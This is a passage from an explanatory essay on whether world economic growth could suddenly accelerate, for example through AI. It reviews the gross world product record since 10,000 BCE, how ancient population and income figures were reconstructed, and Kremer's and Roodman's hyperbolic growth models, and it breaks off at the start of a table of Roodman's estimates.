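# Using long-run growth models to judge whether economic growth will suddenly accelerate

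## The question and the growth record behind it

Long-run growth models are sets of equations that describe how an economy's output changes over centuries or millennia. Economists build them to explain why the world economy grew very slowly for thousands of years and then, in the last few hundred, began to grow fast. Some economists also use them to forecast growth. The models usually track gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP now grows by roughly 3% a year. Could that rate rise to several times its present level within years or decades, and how much can we learn about this from a model fitted to the past?

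Most of the current interest comes from artificial intelligence, and forecasts of its effect on growth differ widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with others who think AI could plausibly push GWP growth above 30% a year. Present growth is compatible with either forecast. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The IMF attributes part of this growth to AI investment, but none of these rates would be unusual for the past fifty years.

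### The record since 10,000 BCE

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double in size. At a constant yearly rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a close approximation. Growth of 1% a year doubles output in about 70 years, 3% in about 23, and 0.05% in about 1,400. The approximation is less accurate at high rates. At 30%, it gives 2.3 years, while the true figure is 2.6.

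In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) assembled a gross world product (GWP) series that starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each. The growth rates and doubling times below are calculated from his totals. The last row extends his totals using yearly growth rates from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Period | GWP at end (billion 1990 $) | Income per person at end (1990 $) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
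|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2.02 | 404 | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 22.2 | 444 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 78.4 | 467 | 0.13% | 550 |
| 1–1000 CE | 120 | 453 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 625 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 741 | 712 | 0.31% | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 884 | 0.84% | 83 |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 1,543 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 2,104 | 1.8% | 39 |
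| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4,081 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2000 | 36,806 | 6,057 | 3.1% | 22 |
| 2000–2019 | 73,640 | 9,663 | 3.7% | 19 |
| 2019–2025 | about 86,000 | – | 2.5% | 28 |

The older entries are rough reconstructions. The last row weights countries at market exchange rates, which give fast-growing poorer countries less weight than Roodman's purchasing-power dollars do, so it probably understates growth on his measure. It also includes the pandemic year 2020, when world output fell by 3.0%.

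Even with those allowances, the rise is enormous but uneven. Growth slowed in the first millennium CE and again between 1913 and 1950, and the period of fastest growth in the table ended half a century ago.

### Population and income per person

GWP is population multiplied by average income, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. For most of history, nearly all GWP growth came from population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, population in Roodman's series rose about 110-fold, while average income rose by a little over half.

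In what economists call the Malthusian regime, population growth absorbs the gains in output, and income per person stays near subsistence. A better plough or a new crop ends up feeding more people at about the old standard of living. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, found a trace of this behaviour from the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War, when world population grew faster at higher levels of world income per person.

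The demographic transition, a fall in death rates and then in birth rates, ended the regime. Families in richer societies began to have fewer children, so extra output could raise incomes. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as Roodman notes in his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, where he did this work. GWP grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, with about 1.2 percentage points coming from population growth and about 2.5 from growth in income per person.

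### The steady frontier

Growth in the leading economies over the last two centuries looks quite different from the table. Roodman estimates that US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling every 41 years, and the series has stayed very close to that path.

In such comparisons, the United States represents the frontier, the economies that already use the most productive methods known. A frontier economy has nobody to copy, so it needs new methods to keep raising income per person. A poorer country can also import machines and techniques from elsewhere, which can let it grow much faster for a while. This catch-up growth fades as the gap closes, as it did in Japan. Roodman's figures show how much difference catch-up makes. From 2000 to 2019, average income grew by 2.5% a year worldwide and by 0.7% in France, which he uses as his long-run proxy for the frontier.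 Since catch-up is temporary, only frontier growth can raise world income per person indefinitely.

The growth record therefore contains two patterns that lead to different forecasts. Extending the acceleration of GWP over millennia gives extraordinary growth within decades, while extending the steady frontier rate gives about 2% a year, plus whatever population growth and catch-up still add.

The two facts are compatible because they describe different quantities over different periods. Growth in total US output has probably slowed. The US population grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s and by 0.7% in the 2010s, so if income per person grew at 1.7% throughout, total growth fell from about 4.6% to 2.4%. But the steady growth in income per person came from an earlier acceleration. In Roodman's French series, income per person rose by about 0.03% a year between 1 CE and 1820, and by about 1.5%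 a year from then to 2019. Why the rate then settled is a question for growth theory, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to project it forward.

### Exponential, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

In this literature, "exponential" growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. It doesn't mean "very fast", as it does in everyday speech. An economy that doubles every 25 years, from 100 to 200 to 400 to 800, is growing exponentially at 2.8% a year.

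Growth is accelerating, or superexponential, when the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. In the series 100, 110, 132, 172, 240, for example, the increases are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An economy that kept growing this way would eventually exceed any given size, but its size would still be finite on every date.

Hyperbolic growth is the form of acceleration that fails this last condition. Suppose output starts at 100, reaches 200 after 100 years, 400 after 150 and 800 after 175. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into the first 200 years. The usual equation is

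growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is output, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, the exponent that says how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Any B above zero makes it hyperbolic, and the time left until the equation reaches infinity is 1 / (B × the current growth rate). In the example B is 1 and growth starts at 0.5% a year, hence the 200 years.

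No real economy can produce an infinite amount. Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation becomes inaccurate beyond some range, which leaves open how much of the predicted rise towards infinity is credible.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Building more factories doesn't by itself explain a rising growth rate, because doubling the workers, machines and skills only roughly doubles output. The explanation also has to include technology, which economists measure as total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined capital and labour. If a country employs 10% more of both and produces 15% more, its TFP has risen by about 4.5%. Roodman borrows an example from the economist Paul Romer. People once used iron oxide only as a pigment, but later, with better instructions, they put the same material on plastic tape to record video.

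Instructions are unusual among economic goods because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without using them up. Every farmer who hears of a crop rotation can follow it, whereas an ox can work only one field at a time.

Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy illustrates this with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each factor instead of one. Each stock triples from 2 to 6, and output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36. Growth has accelerated from a factor of 4 per generation to a factor of 9. If technology had stayed constant,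 output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4, without accelerating.

The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more people of exceptional talent, whose discoveries benefit everyone. In a Malthusian world, those discoveries raise output, the extra output supports more people, and more people make more discoveries. If this loop governed history, population should have grown faster as it got larger. Consistent with this, De Long cites a calculation by Michael Kremer that until 1950 the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which means a scale effect of about 1 in the equation above. The demographic transition then broke the loop, because extra output no longer led to more people. The modern case for AI-driven growth is that machines able to do human work could restore the loop.

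### How large an acceleration

People who argue about an acceleration often have changes of very different size in mind.

A modest acceleration would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year. This would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 23 and leave output about 10% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. (Acemoglu's estimate for AI is less than 2% in total over ten years, at most a fifth of that.) World growth has changed by more than this from one long period to the next, as the rows for 1913–1950 and 1950–1973 show. Evidence on a change this small has to come from recent productivity and investment figures, since nobody can measure ancient output precisely enough to detect a one-point difference in annual growth. Even in recent figures, a lasting one-point shift takes years to detect because annual growth varies so much. World output fell by 3.0% in 2020 and rose by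 6.5% in 2021.

At 10% annual growth, output would double every seven years and grow elevenfold in 25, compared with about twofold at 3%. Some countries, such as post-war Japan, have grown nearly that fast while catching up with richer ones, but the world as a whole has nobody to catch up with. A forecast of 10% therefore needs a reason to expect new technology, or new workers of some kind, to arrive faster than they ever have in the leading economies. The long record gives such a forecast a little support. The growth rate rose about sevenfold between 1500–1820 and 1870–1913, so a tripling has a precedent, though that rise was spread over generations.

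The largest acceleration in question is to growth of 30% a year, ten times the present rate, which Davidson (2021) calls explosive growth in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Output would double every two or three years and, if that rate lasted 25 years, grow about 700-fold. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson observes that growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% and only a few hundred to climb from 0.3% to 3%. Naively extending that sequence gives 30% within a few decades. He also lists the obvious objection that 30% is far outside anything yet observed. Because growth has never risen tenfold from a rate as high as today's, the argument has to rest on a mechanism, and on showing that no slow, unautomated task would hold back the rest of the economy.

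Evidence for one of these changes doesn't carry over to the next. An investment boom that raises world growth by half a percentage point is good evidence about a modest acceleration but almost none about an explosive one.

### Outside and inside views

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters check their reasoning about a particular case against the record of similar cases. Reasoning from the details of the case is now called the inside view, and reasoning from the record, or base rates, is called the outside view.

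Roodman describes a plausible inside view of world growth. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in frontier economies keeps growing at about 1.7% a year, catch-up growth ends, and growth in gross world product (GWP) settles at 2.5% a year or less. For his outside view, Roodman sets those details aside and looks at how growth has changed in the past. It has accelerated markedly at least twice, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and hardly anyone foresaw either.

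The base rate of accelerations depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of GWP. Two accelerations in the 12,000 years of the table imply a chance of less than 2% per century. But GWP has doubled about fifteen times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% annual growth it would double about four more times in the coming century. Two accelerations in fifteen doublings therefore imply a chance of somewhat under one half for that century. With only two cases, neither estimate deserves much trust.

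A fitted model is a more careful version of the same count. It uses every entry in the series, estimates how the growth rate varied with the size of the economy and how much it varied around that pattern, and produces a range of future paths. Those paths are reliable only if the process that produced past growth continues. Before bringing in any theory, Davidson gives the steady modern trend more weight for the near future because its data are more recent and better. He gives the long acceleration increasing weight at longer horizons. That seems a sensible starting point, although it leaves the weights to judgement.

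The inside view, which means reasoning from the specifics of the present case, can also lead people to forecast faster growth, as it does for those who expect AI systems to take over most research. The outside view has a different weakness. It depends on the oldest figures in the table, which are guesses about population multiplied by an assumed subsistence income.

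## How estimates of output and population over thousands of years are made

Roodman calculated each entry in his GWP series by multiplying population by income per person. No one recorded the number or income of the four million people with whom the series begins.

### Population

For population since 10,000 BCE, Roodman relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and Richard Jones. The book graphs the population of each country or region and marks totals every century or half-century. Guinnane (2021), a critic, describes their methods in detail in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*.

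Where a census existed, McEvedy and Jones could start from the earliest one and work backwards. In principle, they could calculate the population in 1500 by taking the population in 1600, subtracting the century's births, and adding its deaths and net emigration. But good records of births and deaths are rare, and most countries held no modern census before the nineteenth century. For earlier dates, McEvedy and Jones often assumed that a country's population had grown at the same rate as a similar country's, or estimated how many people its type of economy could have fed.

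For population before 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses only three figures, which Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in one million BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey got the second by multiplying a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Newer estimates aren't clearly better. Roodman checked one that gives half a million people and found that its stated density and area multiply to 9.65 million, so he kept Deevey's.

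Combining estimates from two sources can add or remove apparent growth. Deevey's 3.34 million for 25,000 BCE and the atlas's four million for 10,000 BCE together imply growth of 0.0012% a year, while Deevey's own figures for both dates imply 0.0031%. Kremer noticed this problem and used Deevey's growth rate for that interval in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 paper that many later authors took their data from.

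The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), built to map past land use, includes error ranges. The table compares Kremer's series with the HYDE version 3.2 estimates in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017).

| Date | Kremer (millions) | HYDE 3.2 (millions) | HYDE range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 4.4 | under 0.01–8.9 |
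| 5000 BCE | 5 | 19 | 2–36 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 232 | 58–406 |
| 1000 | 265 | 323 | 176–568 |
| 1700 | 610 | 592 | 444–740 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,643 | 1,561–1,725 |

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues give the error in their estimates as plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE, 25% for 1700 and 5% for 1900. They don't say how likely the true value is to fall inside these ranges.

Kremer's and HYDE's population series disagree most about 5000 BCE, and whether growth appears to accelerate dramatically or mildly depends on that one uncertain estimate. In Kremer's figures, population grew about sixteen times faster in the five thousand years after that date than in the five thousand years before it. In HYDE's central figures, it grew less than twice as fast.

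Elsewhere the published series look similar, and Roodman reports that they rarely differ by more than 30%. Much of this agreement comes from copying. Angus Maddison, the economist whose income estimates underlie most of this work, took most of his population figures before 1500 from McEvedy and Jones. Guinnane calculates that Maddison changed only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. HYDE draws on both McEvedy and Jones and Maddison. De Long used Kremer's series, remarking that agreement between sources doesn't make them correct. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also reused Kremer's figures, but used the 1990 population for the year 2000 so that his model could run in 25-year steps. By HYDE's estimates, this left out about 780 million people.

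### Guinnane's criticism, and what survives it

McEvedy and Jones were candid about their methods. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." They printed population totals for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, although they found nothing on which to base a calculation for that period. Their series for Burma starts in 400 BCE, but the sources they had were a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses beginning in 1871. Guinnane mainly criticizes the economists who later treated such numbers as data.

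For anyone who fits growth models, Guinnane's most damaging criticism is circularity. McEvedy and Jones put world population in 1 CE 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 CE, and defended this by saying that it fitted better on the exponential curve they believed population had followed. Guinnane takes them to have assumed a constant growth rate until the late Middle Ages. An economist who fits a curve to their estimates for those centuries will partly recover the curve they assumed. They also tended to infer population from the state of the economy, which causes a similar problem because many economists then use population as evidence of how the economy was doing.

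The country figures have further defects. In 35% of countries, the population estimate exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000. Afghanistan's estimate is half of Iran's at every date before 1900. Rounding adds error that varies with a country's size. Portugal's estimate rises from 0.9 million in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%, but the unrounded figures could imply growth of anywhere from under 20% to about 60%.

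Some economists made matters worse by dividing the atlas's regions into modern countries. Countries from the same region then all have the same growth rate, so the extra rows add no information about growth. Guinnane reran a well-known study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who credit the potato with raising population in the Old World. When he dropped the African countries created in this way, the estimated effect fell only from 0.0325 to 0.0296, but it was no longer statistically significant, mostly because its margin of error grew.

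A world total avoids some of these problems. It doesn't require anyone to divide up regions, and although McEvedy and Jones rounded totals above 100 million to the nearest five million, that error is trivial compared with a range of plus or minus 75%. Errors in different countries also partly cancel when added together, but less than they would if they were independent, because McEvedy and Jones gave similar countries the same growth rates and applied one view of history to all of them.

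The HYDE ranges allow a rough check on whether population growth sped up. One combination very unfavourable to acceleration is only 10,000 people in 10,000 BCE and 406 million in 1 CE. On those figures, population grew by about 0.11% a year over the ten thousand years before 1 CE and about 0.14% a year from then to 2000, so growth still sped up, but barely. Kremer's judgement that there can be little doubt about a rising growth rate therefore seems right. Whether the rate rose smoothly or in a few jumps is much less certain, because that depends on the figures for intermediate dates, which are often guesses.

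### Income per person

Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and several later dates. He expressed it in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. There was little evidence for the years before 1820. When De Long wrote in 1998, Maddison preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 income stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and by 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

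To estimate world income per person back to one million BCE, De Long used the relationship he had found between population growth and income before the Second World War. He assumed that it had held throughout earlier history, so he could calculate income from population growth. Before his adjustment for new goods, estimated income is about $340 per person when population isn't growing, plus $1,165 for each percentage point of annual growth. Around 1000 CE, population grew by roughly 0.13% a year, which gives $494.

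Roodman doubts that the relationship extends so far back. De Long estimated it from a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian regime, then applied it to the millennia spent inside that regime. Maddison later published figures for some of the same dates, in which income falls from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. In De Long's estimates, it rises from $404 to $494 and then to $512. The comparison shows that even the direction of change depends on the method, but it can't show whose estimates are right, because Maddison's figures are also reconstructions.

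Roodman interpolates instead. He sets income at $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and uses Maddison's values for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, with some updates for Western Europe. He fills the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income rises in proportion to the logarithm of population. For example, when population has completed half of its proportional rise between two of Maddison's dates, he assumes income has too.

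The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and in Kremer's table world population falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400. Historians think that average income in Europe rose afterwards, as the Malthusian account predicts when fewer people share the same land. In Roodman's series, however, world income per person falls from $551 to $541, because this rule ties it to population. GWP therefore drops by about 4.5%. A 3% rise in average world income would have kept it level.

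An imputed figure is calculated from other figures because no observation exists. Here the imputation implies that the world was poorer when its population was smaller. This resembles the central assumption of the models economists fit to the series, that larger economies are more productive. The imputation therefore makes such a model fit the fourteenth century a little better, whatever incomes actually were at the time. Roodman points out the anomaly and repeats his analysis with De Long's income figures, which changes the estimates but not their general character.

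### Series built from archives

Guinnane proposes redoing the historical work. For England, E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked back from the 1841 census to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration. Their results contradict the atlas even on whether growth sped up or slowed down. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26% a year in 1650–1700 and by 0.10% a year in 1700–1750. Wrigley and Schofield estimate that it shrank by 0.07% a year in the first period and grew by 0.26% a year in the second.

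Similar work exists for incomes. English output series go back to the thirteenth century, and economists use them to date changes in the growth rate. For France, Leonardo Ridolfi reconstructed incomes from 1280 onwards using wages and prices in original records, including records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Other historians can check such estimates against the documents, which they can't do with a population figure that someone chose to fit a curve.

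Since 2010, former colleagues of Maddison have collected this research in the Maddison Project. *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2014) reports that new work on the period before 1820 changed the accepted income levels for Western Europe and confirmed Maddison's for Asia. The current release covers 169 countries up to 2022 (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024, *Maddison Project Database 2023*). It includes income estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. *The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) states that these estimates confirm that some places grew before 1820 but that the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards.

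A series for gross world product (GWP) requires world totals, which the new research doesn't supply for early dates. Our World in Data notes that some country series in the Maddison Project start in 1 CE, while the project's regional estimates start in 1820. Roodman therefore kept Maddison's 2010 totals as his base.

Comparing countries adds another uncertainty. To put French and Chinese incomes on one scale, researchers choose a benchmark year, compare price levels in that year, and extend the comparison back in time using each country's growth rates. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2025) examine the biases that result from using benchmarks in 1990, in 2011 and in several years at once. Changing the benchmark can change estimates of past incomes even without new historical evidence.

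HYDE also has a recent revision, version 3.5, which Klein Goldewijk (2025) released in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*. It uses radiocarbon dates and archaeologists' assessments to establish when and where farming began. This evidence could help with the disputed millennia around 5000 BCE, but knowing when farming began in a region isn't enough to determine how many people lived there.

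### New goods

Maddison's method values past output at recent prices and makes no allowance for goods that people in the past couldn't buy at any price. De Long observes that he would be very unhappy if he could spend his present income only on things that existed before 1800, yet by Maddison's measure he would be no poorer. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1997 that this omission causes standard statistics to greatly understate growth over the past two centuries.

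De Long tried to correct for the omission of new goods. In some growth models, true output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. He judged that about three-quarters of world spending went on goods that didn't exist in 1800. If the old goods account for a quarter of spending, the range of goods has grown roughly fourfold, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an additional factor of four, a choice he called "somewhat arbitrary". The adjustment raises the estimated increase in world income per person between 1800 and 2000 from about 8-fold to about 34-fold, which adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

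The adjustment also makes the modern acceleration look sharper. De Long divides every income before 1800 by the same factor, so growth rates before that date don't change and all the added growth comes after it. Roodman objects that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. He leaves out all such adjustments because he can't measure the earlier gains.

His objection matters even though medieval change was slow, because measured growth was slow too. A fourfold gain in quality over the thousand years to 1800 would add only 0.14 percentage points a year, but measured GWP grew by less than 0.2% a year between 1000 and 1500. Nobody knows whether the true gain was anywhere near fourfold. These series almost certainly understate modern growth because they miss improvements in quality, and they may understate earlier growth by a similar proportion.

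### Choices before fitting a model

An analyst first has to decide when the series begins. Going back to one million BCE adds Deevey's three figures. But one equation then has to describe humans both before and after the development of language, which Roodman places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE. Starting in 1820 would give much better data but leave out almost all of the long acceleration that the model is meant to explain.

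Closely spaced estimates don't always add evidence. Annual GWP figures exist from 1950, but Roodman keeps only one per decade because the recessions and recoveries in them might distort a model's estimate of the long-run trend. The catalogue entry for *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2* lists a population figure for every thousand years before 1 CE and for every century from then to 1700. Many of these appear to be interpolations, so treating them as separate observations would make a model's results look more certain than they are. Roodman avoids HYDE's population figures for this reason, although he uses its error ranges.

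He uses them to set weights, giving each observation

weight = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

where h is the stated error as a fraction. The weight is 0.33 for 10,000 BCE, 0.47 for 1 CE, 0.89 for 1700 and almost 1 today. A third of full weight seems generous for a population that could have been anywhere between almost nothing and nine million. Nor can weights correct an error that runs in the same direction across many dates, such as one that comes from McEvedy and Jones's belief about the shape of the curve.

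The last decision is whether to model total output or income per person. Roodman prefers total output because his equation describes a society reinvesting part of what it produces in people, equipment and ideas, and income per person is a ratio, which can't be reinvested. Early GWP growth was mostly population growth, so a GWP model depends heavily on the atlas, while a model of income per person depends on the assumed $400 and the few early dates Maddison covers. The French series avoids both problems from 1280 onwards, but it covers only one country for little more than seven centuries. Roodman had to fill in its values for 10,000 and 5000 BCE with the world average.

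## Fitting one accelerating curve to all of history

The simplest model that anyone has fitted to these series has a single variable, the size of the economy or of the population. Its rule is the hyperbolic equation, with g for the growth rate and y for the size:

g = s × y^B

An analyst estimates s and B from the whole series, then applies the same two values to ancient farming, the Industrial Revolution and the future. The forecast depends mostly on B, the scale effect.

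### From the equation to an end date

The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so multiplying the rule by y gives the yearly change itself:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

This equation is easier to solve for 1/y^B than for y. As the economy grows, 1/y^B shrinks, and its rate of change turns out to be constant:

d(1/y^B)/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −s × B

If the economy starts at size y₀, then after t years

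1/y^B = 1/y₀^B − s × B × t

A positive number that falls at a constant speed reaches zero on a definite date, and as 1/y^B approaches zero, y grows without limit. Dividing the starting value by the speed gives the time left, 1/(s × B × y₀^B). Since s × y₀^B is the starting growth rate g₀,

time left = 1 / (B × g₀)

Any positive B therefore gives an end date. Commenting on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argues that the important question is whether B is above zero, though some of the debate has been about whether it equals 1.

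The date still depends heavily on B. At 3% growth, the time left is about 61 years if B is 0.55 and 33 years if B is 1. If B were only 0.1, it would be 333 years. The starting growth rate matters just as much. With B at 0.55, starting from 2% instead of 3% lengthens the wait from 61 years to 91.

The formula also holds at every later date, so the growth rate has doubled when half the time to infinity has passed, and has risen tenfold, from 3% to 30%, when a tenth of it remains. The tenfold rise takes 55 years if B is 0.55 and 30 years if B is 1. By then the economy has grown by a factor of 10^(1/B), which is about 66 if B is 0.55 and 10 if B is 1. A forecast of explosive growth therefore requires the equation to hold over that range of output, but not all the way to infinity.

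### Why population growth might follow this rule

Kremer derived the rule for population in 1993 from two premises: technology limits population, and more people produce more ideas. He starts with output

Y = A × P^α

where A is technology and P is population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is less than 1, and adding workers lowers output per worker. Income per person is A / P^(1−α).

The Malthusian premise is that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it's below. Kremer's simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately, which keeps income per person at that level. P^(1−α) must then rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α. With that share, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

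For ideas, he assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, doubling the population then doubles the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = r × P

where r is research productivity per person. Putting the two premises together gives

growth rate of P = r / (1−α) × P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

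The exact value of 1 for B depends on the assumption that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. Kremer also considers a more general version proposed by the economist Charles Jones. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount, that amount is a shrinking percentage of the existing stock of technology. Population growth is then proportional to P^α, so B is about two-thirds. The model therefore still has an end date when ideas get harder to find in this sense.

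### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990, comparing the population at the start of each interval with its average growth rate during the interval. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population. When he dropped everything before 200 BCE, the estimate rose only slightly, to 0.54.

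Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, instead of assuming that it was 1. Giving longer intervals more weight, he found a B of 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for the whole period. Leaving out the intervals that begin in 1970 and 1980, when the demographic transition was slowing population growth, raised it to 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Without the weights, the estimates were 1.43 for the whole period and 0.91 with those intervals left out. Kremer warns against taking these figures too literally, because a fairly wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

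Errors in the population data don't necessarily favour Kremer's result. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too fast. Random errors therefore tend to pair low populations with high growth rates, the opposite of what the model predicts. Kremer adds that if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming constant growth, that would also make acceleration harder to detect. So the circularity that Guinnane complains of partly works against Kremer's conclusion. It could still distort the shape of the curve, since assuming constant growth up to the late Middle Ages and faster growth afterwards would exaggerate the change between the two periods.

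The regressions reject the idea that population growth was unrelated to population size, but they don't show that one smooth curve describes history better than a few distinct eras with different growth rates.

In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to income. Technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person rises and brings on the demographic transition. Kremer therefore did not expect population to become infinite, which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had facetiously predicted would happen in November 2026.

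### Regions cut off after the last Ice Age

World totals provide only one history to test. Kremer found a few more in regions that lost contact with each other around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. If those regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people, so they should have advanced faster and become more densely populated by 1500.

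The table gives Kremer's figures for that date. To calculate the predicted densities, he chose the research productivity that reproduces the density of the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) and applied it to the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
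| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia had hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

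This is probably Kremer's most persuasive evidence that size matters, because it doesn't depend on how population changed between 10,000 BCE and 1500. But there are only five cases, and a larger landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the numbers much less well than it fits the ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the density that Kremer reports for the Americas, and it requires research productivity about six times as high as his regressions on world population imply. He suggests several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and limited contact across the Sahara, which makes the Old World less of a single region than the table implies.

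### Adding chance to the equation

Kremer fitted his exponents by least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest total of squared gaps between predicted and observed growth rates. Roodman rejects this method because it treats chance inconsistently. Under the hyperbolic rule, an unexpected event that makes an economy larger also makes it grow faster, so the effect compounds. Over a thousand years, this produces a lopsided range of possible outcomes, in which the economy ends up far larger in a few cases than in the rest. Least squares instead adds a random error to the average growth rate of each interval, whether that interval lasts ten years or five thousand.

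Roodman instead makes chance part of growth at every moment:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The term with s is the accelerating growth from reinvested output. The term with δ adds a constant rate of growth or, if δ is negative, a constant rate of loss as people die, machines wear out and knowledge disappears. In the last term, dW is a random step up or down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. One set of parameters gives a probability distribution for GWP after any length of time, so the model can be fitted to unevenly spaced observations.

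He estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed series most probable when each figure is predicted from the one before. To compare this method with least squares, he simulated many histories with B set to 0.552 and estimated B from each one both ways. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for least squares. The least-squares estimates were also slightly too high on average. The comparison favours his method because his own equation generated the histories, but it does show how imprecise least squares can be if history works roughly as he assumes.

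Roodman chose this form for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, by turning it into a model familiar from finance. But it also means that the same B governs both the acceleration and the way shocks grow with the economy. Nothing in economic history requires the two to be linked, and he acknowledges that linking them may make the model's estimate of history's randomness wrong.

### The estimates

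In Roodman's preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade after 1950, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from actual GWP in 2019, GWP reaches infinity by 2047 in half of its possible futures. Roodman calls 2047 the median explosion year, and in his account for Open Philanthropy he gives it a 95% range of 16 years either way.

The table compares this fit with his others. The series that begin in 10,000 BCE use one figure per decade after 1950, except where noted.

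| Series | B | Median explosion year |
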